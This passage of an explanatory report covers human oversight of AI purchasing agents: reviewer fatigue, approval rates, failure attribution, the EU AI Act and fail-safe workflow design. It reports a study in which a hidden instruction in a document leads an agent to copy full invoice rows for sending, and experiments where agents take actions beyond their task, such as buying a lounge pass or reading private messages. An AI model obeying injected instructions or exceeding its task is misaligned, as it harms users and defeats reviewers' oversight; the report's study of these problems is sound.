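| Detector catches 95% of errors but flags 15% of correct handoffs | 1,580 | 6% | 79 | 5 |

Better agents hardly reduce reviewers' workload, because most flags are false alarms about correct work. Better agents also make the job more monotonous, because reviewers see about 62 false alarms for every real error. A company that wants to save its reviewers' time should start by reducing false alarms.

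### Attention and skill

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every flagged error. Research on older kinds of automation gives several reasons to doubt this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer did the routine work while a person watched it and took over when something went wrong. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, the paper said that even a highly motivated person cannot stay alert to rare faults for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Making the person keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

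Those experiments apply most directly to people who review the 9,425 handoffs that the detector did not flag, of which only about one in 470 is wrong. Reviewing the flagged handoffs is less monotonous because one in seven is a real error, but it becomes more like a vigilance task as the agents improve.

Operators who no longer run a plant by hand also gradually lose the ability to do so. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once worked manually, and that the next generation would never have acquired those skills. A new employee who has only ever approved agents' orders may not notice, as a buyer with ten years of experience ordering parts might, that 12,000 is a strange quantity for a particular customer. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, and a purchasing department could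 have its staff process some orders themselves.

People also need time to understand a situation before they can intervene. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to learn what the process was doing. A manager who gets an alert about an order at 4.55 p.m. hasn't had that time to prepare.

An automatic system can make a fault harder to see by compensating for it. If a stock count is wrong, for example, a purchasing agent might keep the shelves full by placing expensive rush orders, and nobody would notice a shortage until the supplier ran out. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, and warned against designing them to get worse gradually, as people do. A company that wants its workflow to degrade gracefully has to make each reduction in service visible to staff.

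### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a manager assumes that an unflagged order must be correct. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice, as when a manager approves 11,700 blanks because the planning agent calculated that number.

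In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental evidence and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. A second signature on a purchase order may therefore add less protection than a manager would expect.

They also found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A manager who approves orders between meetings is normally in this position. A full-time reviewer would have no competing tasks, but would face more of the monotony that Bainbridge described.

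### How often do people just click "approve"?

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

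Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which an outside research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is often called approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain all of it, because people who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner.

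The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, so even a large correction would leave most of those commands approved.

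Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they don't approve everything automatically. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger. But a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent's task required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing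 "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

The people who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unnecessary ones, and those with a model's help blocked 53.9 per cent. The people who wrote rules blocked only about 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent for the group that saw every action.

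It isn't clear why the rule-writers were more lenient. The "never" rules explain part of the gap in approvals, because they removed some of the actions that people were most likely to refuse, but they can't explain why the group blocked less overall. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. Some of the actions were also fairly harmless. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

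Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, although the groups blocked very different numbers of actions. A company therefore can't judge how well its reviewers are doing by how confident they feel.

### What the reviewer gets to see

Even an attentive person can approve a bad action if the request leaves out the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told by its user to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. When the agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

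In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in email, document sharing or purchasing. The volunteers worked with one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
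| The same, with the user's rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better also seemed to help. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new one, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, so the data are compatible with no benefit. In cases that depended on a connection across several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

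These results suggest how much the opening calculation leaves out. If reviewers approved 55 per cent of the 80 flagged errors, 44 would get through along with the 20 unflagged ones, for a total of 64 out of 100. The total would be about 39 with the best display and 89 at the rate in Anthropic's test. The real figures could be lower, because a flag warns reviewers to look for a problem and the participants in these experiments had no such warning. They could also be higher, because half of the requests that Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues showed participants were unsafe, and people who see errors less often may pay less attention.

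For the parts maker, the short description would be "Send purchase order for 11,700 blanks to the forge". A more useful request would add that this is 13 times the usual order and show the email's "1,200.0" next to the 12,000 on file. A conventional program should assemble these facts, not the agent that misread the email.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, somebody has to work out which agent caused it and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the brake-lever order, the decisive error is the first agent's record of 12,000. Correcting the purchase order would also have saved the forge's metal, but that step came after the misreading.

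Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 agent systems to build a test collection. This took more than 84 hours in total, because they had to follow each agent's work and sometimes visit the websites it had used. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested language models on the same job. The best method for finding the responsible agent gave a model the whole record at once and was right 53.5 per cent of the time. The best method for finding the exact step, in which the model read one step at a time and stopped when it saw a mistake, was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero. On the more elaborate system they tested, combining two methods raised accuracy at finding the step from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent,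 but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole record once.

The best results since then are much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on which earlier ones. The model marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and where it went, and estimates which correction would have made the task succeed. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of popular films, a second agent overlooks one film when it compares the table with another list, and the final answer is five instead of six. The map leads from the wrong total back through the comparison to the table. The table contains the missing film, so the error must be in the comparison.

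| Test collection | Responsible agent named correctly | Exact step named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' failures, best methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same failures, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro (part), DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models account for some of the progress, and better methods account for the rest. With GLM-5.2, the model used for DeFA's best results, the one-step-at-a-time method found the exact step in 27.2 per cent of the original failures.

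The last row comes from an easier test. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failure in Who&When Pro is a successful run with one controlled error inserted to make it fail. The cause is therefore known, and the steps before it come from a run that succeeded. Even the simplest method, reading the whole record at once with GLM-5.2, found the exact step in 69.7 per cent of these cases, against 17.9 per cent of the original failures. The brake-lever order resembles the easier test because one clear mistake caused it. A failure that grew out of several doubtful decisions would be harder to trace.

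A failure may not have a single cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that it is often a mistake to look for one faulty step. It also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. For example, if most labelled errors come near the start of a record, a program that always guesses an early step will score well.

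Cost limits the use of more thorough methods. *CoLFA* (2026) finds that searching and verifying each suspicious step takes many more tokens than a single reading, for relatively small gains in accuracy. A company could reserve these methods for its most expensive failures.

For routine failures, looking for patterns may be enough. Although Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual cases, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. If the parts maker's first agent accounts for most of the suspected errors in a month, an engineer has good reason to examine it first. But attribution can only identify a step that took place. It will identify the agent that wrote 12,000, but the company still has to notice that nobody had set up a check between that agent and the forge.

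### When nobody sees the whole chain

All these methods start from a complete record, which a real supply chain may not have. The parts maker's record begins with the salesperson's email and ends when the company sends the purchase order, which is where the forge's record begins. The companies that supply the language models may hold more details about how the models behaved. An engineer at the forge who investigates the surplus blanks will find that the forge's agent read the order correctly and accepted it under the normal rules.

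No experiments seem to have tested how people supervise a chain when each company sees only its own part. In the closest study, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, reviewers approved far more unsafe requests when they saw only the final action. The forge's staff are in a similar position, and a better screen wouldn't let them see an email they don't have.

Departments in a single company can have the same difficulty if each one measures only its own work. Suppose four departments each handle 99 per cent of orders correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 orders, each manager sees only about 100 errors, but almost 400 orders leave the company with at least one. The company will see the larger number only if somebody compares finished orders with what customers asked for. That person also needs the authority to ask any department to change its part of the process.

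### Before, during or after the action

People can supervise agents by approving an action before it happens, watching the agents as they work and stopping them when necessary, or reviewing the work later.

| | Approval beforehand | Monitoring with power to stop | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each selected action waits for a person | None, unless somebody intervenes | None |
| Effect on a bad order | Can prevent it | Can prevent it if the person reacts in time | Can't prevent it, but may prevent the next one |
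| What the reviewer can know | The request and any evidence the company attaches | What is happening now, perhaps with little history | The full internal record and the outcome |
| Likely weakness | People approve out of habit | Attention lapses | The loss has already happened |

Whether an action can be undone matters most. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which drew on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they cared whether they could reverse an agent's action and work out afterwards what it had done, as well as whether the agent had permission. How closely they watched the agent depended on the risk, but also on their trust in it, the time available and how tired they were.

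A person needs to approve the parts maker's order to the forge before it is sent, because the forge's agent may accept it within seconds. Someone monitoring the order would have only those seconds to read it, look up the customer's history and find the email. Monitoring suits slower processes. For example, if an agent releases a large order in weekly batches, a person who notices a problem in the first week can still stop the rest.

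Reviewing afterwards is best for work that the company can easily correct, such as an internal stock report. It can also reveal problems that a reviewer would miss when approving orders one at a time. A reviewer who sees 300 orders together may notice that the agent always rounds up, or that its order sizes fluctuate more each month.

### The case for keeping a person in charge

Human review can still be worthwhile despite the low detection rates, because a person can know things that aren't in any of the company's systems. If the salesperson had heard from the bicycle maker's owner over lunch that business was slow, an order for 12,000 levers would seem absurd, even if every document agreed. At the Stockholm café, the staff objected to the 120 eggs because they knew the kitchen had no stove.

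People can also get new information in ways that nobody planned. A buyer who is uneasy about an order can phone the customer, walk to the warehouse or ask a colleague who dealt with the firm years ago. And a buyer reads an email differently from a language model, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake than two models are.

A person can also answer for the result. A named buyer at the parts maker can explain the decision to the forge, and has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to stop a bad order if the buyer has the power to refuse it. Suppliers may also be more willing to sort out a mistake with a person they know, whoever is legally liable.

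Review can be worth paying for even if it catches only some errors. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' experiment, volunteers with the least informative display refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests. Using the previous section's figures of $20 for a check and $32,400 for a bad order, a reviewer who catches that share of errors saves more than the review costs if at least one order in about 730 is wrong. This calculation ignores the cost of refusing good orders, and such refusals were also a problem in the experiment.

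### Does human review only move the blame?

The strongest criticism is that a company or government that relies on reviewers who can't do the job creates a false sense of security. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and argued that the evidence does not support their main assumption, that people can do this effectively. Such policies then make it easier to adopt a faulty system, and they let the agencies that use it and the companies that sell it avoid responsibility for the harm.

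The same could happen in a purchasing department. Suppose one clerk has to handle all 575 flags in an eight-hour day, which leaves 50 seconds for each, without a break. If the clerk approves the misread order, the record will show that a person checked it, even though this check did not make the error any less likely. The clerk will then look responsible, and the manager who set the workload may escape blame.

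The clerk's conditions may be partly to blame, and a company can improve them. Fewer false alarms would give the clerk more time for each case. In the experiment on displays, reviewers who had the rule and the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who had only a short description. Even with the best display, however, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Another reply is that removing the clerk wouldn't make anybody more accountable. Automated checks also miss errors, and a company could blame its supplier for those as easily as it could blame the clerk. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on removing people. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

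A private company has no equivalent of the public review, but it can still demand evidence. Before relying on human approval, the parts maker could slip 50 wrong orders into the normal queue over several months, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching a supplier, and count how many its staff refuse. If they refuse seven, about the rate in Anthropic's test, the company should not count their approval as a serious control. It should also hold the manager who designed the process responsible for that result, along with the clerk who approved the orders.

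### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law takes up the question of whether a person can really supervise a system, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
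- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 in turn requires the company that uses the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

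These requirements are more demanding than a signature, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness of automation bias won't be enough to prevent it. Green's argument implies that a provider would do better to test the system with its intended users.

Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

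Article 14 would not normally cover the parts maker's workflow or the forge's, because ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The parts maker is therefore free to decide who can stop its purchasing agent, and whether that person sees the salesperson's email first. Article 14 might cover a neighbouring stage, such as one where an agent chooses temporary workers for a large order. An agent that serves as a safety component in running an electricity grid could also fall under the Act, but one that only buys office furniture for the grid company would not.

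## How can a workflow be built to fail gracefully?

Anyone who can stop the parts maker's purchasing agent also needs to know what happens to its orders when it stops. An order for brake-lever blanks can usually wait a day, but a hospital's order for surgical gloves may not be able to. A company therefore has to decide what should replace normal service before it chooses its safeguards.

### Which state is safe?

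A safe state is one a system can stay in without causing serious harm while people look for the fault. For a payment, the safe state is usually to stop, because a late payment can incur interest, but money sent to the wrong account may be gone for good. A hospital that stops ordering supplies harms its patients, so its safe state is a reduced service, such as a standing order for the usual quantity from the usual supplier, which needs no agent.

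The longest safe pause in ordering is roughly the number of days the stock will last minus the number of days a delivery takes. A hospital with ten days of gloves and a four-day delivery time can stop ordering them for about six days. It can't pause orders for a drug that will last three days and takes four to arrive. The calculation depends on an accurate stock count, so a hospital that suspects its count is wrong has to send somebody to check the storeroom first.

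One company can have both kinds of work:

| Action | What to do during a fault | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Hold the payment | A late payment is easier to correct than a wrong one |
| Order blanks for an unusually large job | Hold the order and ask | The forge can't uncut the metal |
| Order a hospital's gloves | Repeat the average order from before the fault | Running out would harm patients |
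| Cancel a delivery that is already on its way | Leave the delivery alone | A faulty agent may cancel something the company needs |

The company should run work that can be stopped separately from work that must continue. If one agent handles both payments and glove orders, stopping it to protect the money will also stop the glove orders.

### Limiting the harm

Suppose the parts maker normally orders about 900 blanks a month and sets a cap of three times that, or 2,700. A conventional program should enforce the cap, because a model that misreads a quantity can also misread its limit. The cap has to cover the month's total as well as each order, or the agent could buy 11,700 blanks in five orders that are each under the cap.

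The program's response to an order over the limit also matters. If it trims the order to 2,700 blanks, the order looks plausible to the forge and nobody questions it, but 1,800 of the blanks are surplus. At the prices used earlier, these could cost the parts maker $5,400 once the forge has made them. If the program holds the order and sends the salesperson a query, the error costs about $20. Trimming suits a simulation like the Beer Game, where a spending cap made the worst runs much cheaper, but in a real company it can hide a fault that somebody should investigate.

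Narrow permissions limit the kinds of harm an agent can do. A purchasing agent needs permission to order approved parts from approved suppliers, but not to add suppliers, change bank details or cancel other agents' orders. OWASP's guidance on cascading failures, which Velida quotes in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, recommends short-lived credentials for each task and a policy check separate from the component that plans the work. Velida has applied only some of this advice, in a personal health-data project, so the project illustrates the advice but doesn't show how well it works.

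Separate pools of money and computing capacity prevent one failing task from using up what the others need. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads, each handling one request at a time. Normally 100 threads are enough. Then one request in 20 begins to hang, and each hanging request occupies a thread for 100 seconds before the system gives up. The hanging requests would need 5,000 threads, so about 80 per cent of all requests fail, although only 5 per cent were faulty. One remedy is to limit each client to a quarter of the threads. The parts maker could keep separate budgets for blanks and machine repairs, so that a runaway order for blanks can't use up the money for fixing a broken press.

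Delaying an irreversible action gives the other safeguards time to work. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between agents and their tools and handles each action according to whether it can be undone. The program applies a database change at once, because it can reverse it, but holds an email until all the related steps have succeeded. The researchers ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or a check had rejected the plan.

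| Method | Share of wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Compensating for completed steps afterwards | 80% |
| Returning to a saved state and running again | 40% |
| Atomix, holding the email | 0% |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 60% |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques stopped the wrong emails as well as Atomix, but only because the researchers had written special code for the email tool.

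The last row of the table matters for purchase orders. Atomix immediately carries out actions that can be reversed at a cost, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee. But if cancelling an order late could cost $32,400, the parts maker should hold the order as it would an email, even if the forge allows customers to cancel.

Holding an order helps only if something detects the error before the delay ends. Atomix doesn't check whether a quantity makes sense, but a company can add its own check just before the order is released.

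### Stopping the spread

A timeout limits how long one component waits for another. When a task passes through several components, Google recommends setting one deadline for the whole task and passing on the time that remains. If the task has 30 seconds and the first component uses seven, the next gets 23. Without a shared deadline, a later component may keep working after the earlier ones have stopped waiting. Similarly, if a forge's quote expires at noon, an agent that receives the task at 12.05 should drop it and ask for a new price.

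Many programs retry after a timeout, and when several layers do this, the retries multiply. If the buying agent, the purchasing software and the network program each make up to three attempts, the forge's system may receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one order. In Google's version of this example, each layer makes a first attempt and three retries, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests.

Brooker (2022) points out in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which tend to make it worse. Google describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and these are retried a second later on top of the next 10,100. Then 200 fail, then 300, and the service may eventually crash, although the original load was only 1 per cent too high.

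Google advises retrying at one layer only, waiting longer after each failure, and varying the wait at random so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. A program can also have a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute in total. It should never retry a request that can't succeed, such as an order with a missing part number. Retries add a further cost with agents, because each one may resend the whole conversation to the model.

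A circuit breaker stops the requests altogether for a while. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

- Closed: requests pass through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set time, it opens.
- Open: every request fails immediately, so the faulty service has time to recover. The program that made the request can use a default value or another method.
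- Half-open: after a set time, the breaker lets a few requests through as a test. If they succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again.

The names come from electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed. An administrator can also open or close the breaker by hand.

Typical circuit-breaker settings suit busy websites. With the settings Microsoft (2025) lists, a breaker opens for five seconds if 10 per cent of requests fail within a 30-second period, provided there are at least 100 requests in that period. A parts maker that sends 40 purchase orders a day would never reach that minimum, so its breaker would have to count requests over days or weeks, or open after a single serious fault.

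### Recovering

A retry can do harm even when nothing is overloaded. Suppose the forge's system accepts an order, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The parts maker's agent gets an error and orders again, so the forge has two orders. Engineers prevent this by making the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The buyer gives each order a unique key, and the forge's system ignores a second order with the same key.

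*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with a lost confirmation in simulated business software. It paired each run with an identical one without the fault, to separate poor recovery from poor ability. Two small open models completed 84 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an action, such as a payment, in 53 per cent of trials.

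Adding keys didn't help much at first, because only three of the 12 test tasks used a service that checked them. With two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the recovery rate was 21 per cent with plain retries and 33 per cent with keys. When the researchers made the services in all 12 tasks check the keys, the recovery rate rose to 97 per cent and the duplicates disappeared. The protection therefore depends mostly on the company that receives the order. Even if the parts maker puts a key on every order, duplicates can still go through unless the forge checks the keys.

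The timing of the fault also made a large difference. On four tasks, Sah and colleagues compared plain retries with a method that first checks whether the action has already happened:

| When the fault occurred | Recovery with plain retries | Recovery after checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 77% | 77% |
| Halfway through the action | 0% | 26% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

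Half-finished work was the hardest to repair. All the successes in that row came from one task, in which the agent could look up what had already been done and complete the rest. In the other three tasks, the agent either couldn't see the partial result or couldn't repair it. The researchers added the checking method after their main study. Every run contained only one fault, so the figures provide little evidence about several failures at once.

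A checkpoint saves the state of the work after a completed stage. If a ten-step workflow fails at step nine, it can resume there without repeating the first eight steps, as a software vendor's chief technology officer explains in TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*. An experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues provides some support for checkpoints. They made 30 per cent of tool calls fail in simulated retail customer service. Returning to a saved state led to a clean result in 16 of 30 tasks, compared with 17 for the Atomix method, while most other methods completed almost none.

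But a checkpoint also preserves silent errors. After the first handoff, every checkpoint of the misread order contains the number 12,000, so the workflow has to return to the salesperson's email instead of resuming from the latest checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's conversation and its working environment together, then gives the agent information from its earlier attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong solutions mislead models that read them, so a short note such as "the email says 1,200" may be safer than a record of the failed attempt.

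Restoring a company's own records also doesn't recall anything the company has already sent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat an external action unless the system recorded which actions it had already released.

For work that several systems have already acted on, engineers use a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in *Sagas* (1987) for long database tasks. They divided a long task into a sequence of smaller transactions and gave each one a compensating transaction. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did. For the parts maker, a saga might look like this:

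| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Record the customer's order | Correct the quantity | An entry in the log |
| Reserve money for the blanks | Release the surplus | Nothing |
| Send the purchase order | Ask the forge to reduce it | Metal the forge has bought |
| Book freight | Reduce the booking | A cancellation fee |

The system normally runs the compensating actions in reverse order, starting with the freight. Here it should reduce the purchase order to 900 blanks, because cancelling the whole order would leave the parts maker with too few blanks for a genuine customer.

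Researchers have adapted sagas for language models. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them. POLAR works out the recovery sequence before the action, so a person can inspect it. A buyer at the parts maker might then see "free to cancel until the forge buys aluminium" before approving the order.

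A compensating action can fail or make things worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. For common actions, agreeing on a cancellation message with the supplier in advance would be safer than letting an agent improvise one, as the Stockholm café's agent did in its emergency emails.

### Triggers for failures that return no error

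Breakers and retries respond to easily detected failures, such as an error code or a lost connection. A hallucination causes neither, so an ordinary breaker would stay closed when the forge accepted the order for 11,700 blanks.

Microsoft's software lets a developer decide which results the breaker counts as failures, so a program could treat a suspicious quantity like an error code. It is harder to find a signal that appears when the work is wrong and rarely appears when it is right.

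| Trigger | What it can catch | A likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Range violation | An order for more blanks than the forge can make in a month | The forge has bought a second press, but nobody has updated the limit |
| Unusual order size | 11,700 blanks from a firm that normally orders 900 | The firm has won a large contract |
| Disagreement with an independent forecast | An order far above what past sales suggest | A customer is planning a promotion that the forecast doesn't include |
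| Rising correction rate | Many small errors, each within the limits | A new employee corrects details that others ignored |

The forecast must not draw on the order database, which already contains the 12,000. In a seven-stage workflow tested in *OrchestraBench* (2026), hidden errors spread about 5.5 times less far when the model directing the work received a trusted earlier value and had permission to correct anomalies. The paper attributes most of the benefit to the trusted value, not to the model's own ability to notice errors.

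We can estimate the number of false alarms in advance. Suppose the parts maker sends 40 purchase orders a day, and the triggers for range, size and forecast each flag 1 per cent of correct orders. If the false alarms are unrelated, about 3 per cent of correct orders will set off at least one trigger, or roughly six orders a week. That is few enough for a buyer to check each flagged order while the others go out.

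Switching the whole workflow to a more cautious mode should require stronger evidence. With these figures, three or more false alarms would occur on the same day about once every nine working days, but five or more only once or twice a year, so five flagged orders in a day is a more sensible threshold than three. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, for instance when a trade fair brings in several large orders, so the company should test the threshold on its past orders.

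The correction rate reveals problems more slowly. Suppose staff or suppliers normally correct four of 200 orders a week, or 2 per cent. If the workflow becomes more cautious after ten corrections in a week, chance alone will trigger this in fewer than 1 per cent of weeks. But if the true error rate doubles, the count will reach ten in just over a quarter of weeks, so the company may need almost a month to notice. The trigger also relies on people finding the errors, so a falling correction rate may mean either that the agents have improved or that people have stopped reading the orders.

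### A ladder of modes for purchasing

A company has options between leaving the agent on and turning it off. The ladder below is one possible design for the parts maker, using thresholds from the calculations above.

| Mode | How the company places orders | What moves it to a more cautious mode |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent orders within the normal caps | Five flagged orders in a day, or ten corrections in a week |
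| Tighter caps | The agent orders up to the usual monthly quantity, and larger orders wait for a person | A wrong order reaches a supplier, or the model is unavailable |
| Fixed reorder rule | A conventional program orders a set quantity when stock falls below a set level | The stock count or sales record becomes unreliable |
| Human decision | A buyer places each order from the original documents | Buyers can't keep up, or duplicate orders appear from an unknown source |
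| Halt on new commitments | Nobody places new orders, but existing deliveries continue | (Most cautious mode) |

The cause of the fault should determine which fallback the company uses. If the stock count is wrong, the reorder rule will produce wrong orders too, so a buyer should take over at once. If somebody has stolen the agent's password, the company should halt new commitments immediately. For a hospital's essential supplies, the last fallback would be a standing delivery instead of a halt.

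Falling back to a simpler method has its own risks, and AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never does it. Around 2001, the company's web servers kept shipping times in a temporary store to avoid querying the supply chain database. If the store failed, a server fell back to the database. This worked for months, until the stores all failed at around the same time. The sudden queries locked up the database and took down the whole website. Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide also stopped, because they used the same database.

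The fallback had turned a missing detail on a web page into a much larger failure. AWS prefers to make the normal system more reliable and, where a fallback is essential, to use the fallback as often as possible. The parts maker could let the reorder rule place one in ten routine orders on ordinary days, so staff would know that the rule still works and its quantities are up to date. The company should also check that the buyers could handle the extra work if the agent and the rule failed in the same week.

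The workflow can become more cautious automatically, but it should need evidence and a person's approval to become less cautious again. A network circuit breaker can reasonably test a connection after five seconds, but a delay is no reason to think that an agent has stopped misreading decimal points.

Before restoring the agent's autonomy, the company should find and fix the cause of the error. The agent should then reprocess the orders that went wrong, and similar ones, without sending anything. Finally, it should propose new orders for a period while a buyer or the reorder rule places the real ones, so that someone can compare the two sets of orders.

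The length of this trial depends on how rare the errors need to be. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives approximately

p = 3/n

After 300 orders without an error, the company can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At 40 orders a day, this takes seven and a half working days. The largest orders need a much lower error rate. By the earlier calculation, asking about an order for 11,700 blanks is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 1 in 1,600. Showing that the chance is lower than this would take about 4,800 orders without an error, or 120 working days.

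The company could therefore restore autonomy for small orders within two weeks and keep asking about large ones. The trial must still include orders with quantities from a spreadsheet, the kind that caused the trouble, because three hundred clean orders from other sources would prove little about them.

### What have experiments with agents measured?

The advice on circuit breakers, retry limits and fallbacks comes from engineers who have run large computer services, where it is well tested. But Google, Microsoft and AWS don't measure how much it helps a purchasing agent. Experiments have tested parts of the design with agents, mostly in simulations.

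*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that contains an error without stopping unaffected work. The system records which agents used which outputs. After an alert, it follows the record forwards to isolate the tasks and pending actions that depend on the faulty output, and backwards to narrow down the cause. On the main testbed and in simulated and physical smart homes, it blocked every faulty action after the alert. This is strong evidence for keeping such records, but the system can't contain an error until it receives an alert, which for the misread order would have to come from one of the triggers above.

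*MeshHeal* (2026) tested gray failures, in which agents continue to respond but do so badly. Six agents answered questions in reasoning, mathematics and other subjects, and three agents could do each kind of work. When some agents were persistently degraded, MeshHeal's accuracy remained at 84 per cent, while the AutoGen framework's fell from 79 to 42 per cent. The best rival reached 81 per cent but used more than twice as many tokens as MeshHeal. A company with only one buying agent would benefit less, because it has no other agent to take over.

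*SIGMA* (2026) tests a fallback in traffic control. A language model helps set priorities at junctions, and a simpler configuration takes over when the model fails. When the researchers simulated random failures, the lights kept working, but performance fell further as failures became more frequent, as one would expect when the system spends more time in its weaker mode. The system detected every failure in the simulation, but it would not switch to the fallback if the model gave plausible but wrong priorities.

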